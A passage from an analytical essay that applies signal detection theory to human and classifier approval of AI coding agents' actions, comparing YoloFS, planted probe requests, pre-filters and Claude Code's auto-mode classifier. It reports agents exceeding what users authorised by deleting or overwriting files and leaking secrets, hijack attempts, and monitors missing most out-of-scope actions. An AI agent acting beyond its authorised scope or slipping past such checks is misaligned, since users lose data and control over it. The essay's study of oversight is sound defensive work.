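| Wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

Here d′ measures how well people classified the images. The sceptical group gained slightly less from the advice overall, although the intervals for the two estimates overlap. The only clear difference was that correct advice helped them less. Wrong advice hurt them about as much as it hurt the others.

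We can calculate an approver's d′ and criterion (c) from the same data by treating wrong advice as a harmful request and rejection as a denial. Together, the two groups rejected 55% of wrong advice and 14% of correct advice, which gives a d′ of 1.18 and a c of 0.47. The instruction hardly affected how often people accepted the AI's advice, with rates of 76.8% in the sceptical group and 77.8% in the neutral group. One paragraph of instruction before 216 decisions is a weak treatment, and a stronger warning might have shifted the criterion further.

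### Showing what an action will do

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links real damage to the difference between what a command appears to do and what it does. It covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but people seldom report harm they haven't noticed. The cases where the victim stayed unaware came from security researchers and typically involved stolen passwords or keys. Approvers may therefore learn from mistakenly approving a deletion but not a leak.

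The paper's remedy is YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent's commands run but holds back their changes. It then lists the files the agent created, altered, renamed or deleted, and the user decides whether to keep the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses to prompt the user before an agent opens a sensitive file. Suppose a project contains a malicious component that tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. An ordinary prompt would show only `cargo build`, a routine command that builds a program, whereas the YoloFS prompt would show that the command is trying to access the key and let the user allow or deny it.

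This should raise d′, because a harmful build and a harmless one can have identical commands but different effects. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of their commands noticed and undid the damage in 8. The changes in the other 3 stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. These results don't give a hit rate for people who review the changes.

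The best evidence that approvers benefit from seeing more information still comes from language models, which Kodathala and colleagues tested as approvers using a card generated from the action. Hossain and colleagues found that showing people an action's exact arguments helped slightly at most. Two of their four interfaces also showed the agent's earlier steps. Without those steps, even a careful approver had little chance of recognising most of the unsafe requests.

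Holding changes back also makes it much less harmful to approve a bad command, because the user can still discard a deletion it caused. But someone who reviews a whole afternoon's changes at once may skim them, and rejecting them all could throw away hours of good work. Discarding file changes doesn't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent.

### Planting requests and revealing the answer

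Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The system notifies screeners when they find one, and managers use the scores to decide who needs more training. Planted items may also make people better at finding real ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with letter searches in which real targets were rare. They mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target, and showed people where the target was after they answered. People then found more of the real targets, even though they got no feedback on those. In one experiment, which used eye tracking, the hit rate on real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

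The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people searched for both a T and an O, they improved more at finding a letter the larger its share of the planted targets, and they didn't improve at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking suggests this happened because people looked first at items that resembled the letter planted most often, without inspecting more items in total.

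False alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′ or c, but sensitivity probably improved in their last experiment, at least for the letter planted most often. Hits on that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. If people had only lowered their cut-off, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have roughly doubled, but there was no sign of any increase. In the same experiment, there was a benefit even without feedback, which suggests that people mainly responded to seeing the target more often.

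A company could occasionally replace the text of an approval prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in its coding study, and then tell the approver that the command was planted. If it planted only careless deletions, approvers might get no better at noticing a harmful script with an innocent name. The planted commands would need to cover many kinds of harm, so each kind would appear less often.

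Planting could also make approvers too suspicious. In the earlier example, where 1 real request in 1,000 was harmful, planting 10 harmful requests per 1,000 raised the hit rate of an approver with a d′ of 2 from 44% to 85%, but the approver would also deny 17% of harmless requests. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 100, the total loss over 10,000 real requests would rise from about 717 units to about 1,850. Becker's participants showed no such rise in false alarms, but they were judging letters, which are much easier to tell apart than commands.

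### Putting a filter in front of the approver

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes a filter built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. The filter sent each of an agent's actions to a small model, automatically approved the routine 90%, and passed anything sensitive to a person. A filter can instead block the requests that look harmful and leave the rest to the approver.

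If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a filter that approves 95% of the harmless requests and 11% of the harmful ones leaves the person about 500 harmless requests and 8.9 harmful ones on average, a base rate of about 1.75%. A filter that blocks 89% of the harmful requests and nothing else leaves 9,990 harmless requests and an average of 1.1 harmful ones, a base rate of about 0.01%.

The table shows the expected results for the same approver, with a d′ of 2. "Old" means the cut-off that was best without a filter, and "new" means the one that is best for the requests left after filtering.

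| Filter | Cut-off | Prompts | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions denied | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old | 10,000 | 5.6 | 157 | 717 |
| Approves most harmless requests | Old | 508 | 6.1 | 8 | 616 |
| Approves most harmless requests | New | 508 | 2.0 | 119 | 317 |
| Blocks most harmful requests | Old | 9,991 | 0.6 | 157 | 219 |
| Blocks most harmful requests | New | 9,991 | 1.0 | 6 | 104 |
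| Blocks most harmful requests | No approver | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 110 |

With the approving filter, the person answers a twentieth as many prompts. But the filter approves some harmful requests itself, so slightly more harm gets through than with no filter unless the person becomes much more willing to deny requests. Yan's participants barely changed their criterion when a model removed the easy harmless actions. An employer who installs such a filter should therefore tell approvers that about 1 in 57 of the remaining prompts is harmful, and check whether they act on it.

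After the blocking filter, the approver should approve almost everything. Reading 9,991 prompts then saves only 6 units compared with having no approver. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, each prompt is worth less than a fifth of a second of the approver's time. If the approver keeps the old cut-off, the result is worse than with the filter alone. No real filter blocks only harmful requests, so the last three rows make this design look better than it would be in practice.

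The table's figures also hold only if the remaining requests are as easy to judge as the original ones, and they probably won't be. A filter that approves routine-looking requests leaves the approver with harmless requests that look alarming, while one that blocks obvious threats leaves harmful requests that look routine. If the approver's d′ fell to 1 with the approving filter in place, the lowest possible cost would rise from 317 units to 500.

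In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods applied signal detection theory to a person working with an automatic alarm. They showed that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not generally the best for the machine and person together. For example, the approving filter at the setting in the table flags 89% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, a d′ of 2.87. Its best cut-off without an approver would flag only 74% of harmful requests and 1.3% of harmless ones, for a loss of 389 units. Adding the approver at that stricter setting reduces the loss to 342, but using the looser setting in the table with the approver reduces it to 317. The looser setting produces about 375 more prompts, so it is worthwhile only if the approver spends less than about 20 seconds on each.

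Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on as normal when it stays silent. An approver who sees every request with the filter's verdict shows compliance by denying more readily after a flag and reliance by approving more readily without one. For the approver and filter in the example, the best criterion falls by 1.44 after a flag and rises by 1.08 without one.

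People may get one of these right and the other wrong. Frequent false alarms tend to weaken compliance, while misses that people notice weaken reliance. After the approving filter, more than 98% of the prompts are harmless, so approvers could learn to ignore that the filter singled out those prompts. After the blocking filter, approvers will rarely see a miss, and may rely on the filter even for kinds of harm that it can't detect. An employer can check for these problems by planting harmful requests with and without a flag and measuring the criterion separately for each.

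### Replacing the approver with a classifier

A classifier that answers approval requests in a person's place is a different detector, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. A fair comparison measures both rates for each detector on the same requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares automated approvers for coding agents. It comes close to a fair comparison because it changes only the approval step for most of the systems it tests.

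Anthropic has published hit and false-alarm rates for an early version of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and hits on a separate set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised.

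| | Overeager actions blocked (H) | Harmless actions blocked (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.88 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 3.61 | 0.85 |

The slower stage raises the classifier's sensitivity and also makes it more lenient. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the full classifier missed 5.7%. The 17% miss rate on overeager actions is more realistic, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had denied those 52 actions or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

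Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. The classifier does not see the agent's messages, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. Adding those messages and the results of earlier commands to its input made it worse at catching overeager actions.

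A false alarm also disrupts work less with a classifier than with a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, so the user waits for one retry instead of coming back to a stopped session.

Customers' reports seldom include both error rates. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show whether the blocks were mostly hits or mostly false alarms.

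Apollo Research's tests, in which the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, leave a similar gap. Both figures combine attacks that Apollo shared with Anthropic and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. The improvement extended to the unseen set, where the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate of the strengthened version. Lowering the cut-off by 0.3 standard deviations would reduce misses by the same amount, and would raise false alarms from 0.4% to about 0.9%. Anthropic says it mainly gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and this is a good reason to expect higher sensitivity. Measuring the false-alarm rate before and after the change would show whether sensitivity rose or only the cut-off moved.

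Another test, by Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence about the classifier because the agents resisted nearly every attack without it. None of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without additional safeguards. The extra review made more difference to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, cutting the success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This comparison is useful because it covers ordinary work, but it excludes unflagged sessions and accounts that had not agreed to share their data. Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Flagged cases of serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, reversing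 the order. Anthropic does not report the actual flagging rate for each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, and it doesn't measure how often either mode blocks useful actions.

### Why the same product can miss 17% or 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode a much harder test. They set Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and left many of the requests vague about exactly what the agent could touch. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives these counts:

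| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the authorised scope** | 27 | 115 |
| **Within the authorised scope** | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. Its d′ was about zero, so it did no better on these tasks than blocking a fifth of all actions at random.

Part of the reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without review, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. The published rates imply that these edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. But the classifier did no better than chance on the 160 actions it did judge, blocking 30% of the out-of-scope ones and 32% of the rest.

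Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, offer the best explanation of why checkers miss out-of-scope actions. They ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose automated checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of these actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier commands. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files, but the checker had no way of knowing this because the request didn't say so.

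Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

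Both kinds of error fell, so sensitivity increased. Claude Code's d′ rose from about −0.2 to 3.5. These figures are a best case because the added sentences contained the rules that defined the right answers.

The 17% and 81% miss rates measure performance on different problems. People had recognised Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far. The infrastructure tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often left out the rule for telling them apart. Neither rate applies to agents' actions in general, but a user whose requests are usually vague should expect a miss rate closer to 81%.

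A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the original requests to more capable checkers, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 actions and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model had refused to give a verdict in every case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

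More information about the targets helped only when the checkers knew what the user had allowed. When nine models took the same test without being told this, adding the results of earlier commands and details such as each file's owner barely changed the miss rate, from 58% to 59%. When they were told, adding the same information cut the miss rate from 9% to 1%. Showing an action's effects may likewise do little for an approver who doesn't know what the user allowed.

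A person who approves their own agent's actions has an advantage here because they may know the unstated rule. Someone who meant "delete my old files" can recognise a colleague's name in the command if they read it. A colleague or contractor who approves on the user's behalf would face the same problem as the checkers. None of these studies tested people on the ambiguous tasks, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

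Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentence, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.
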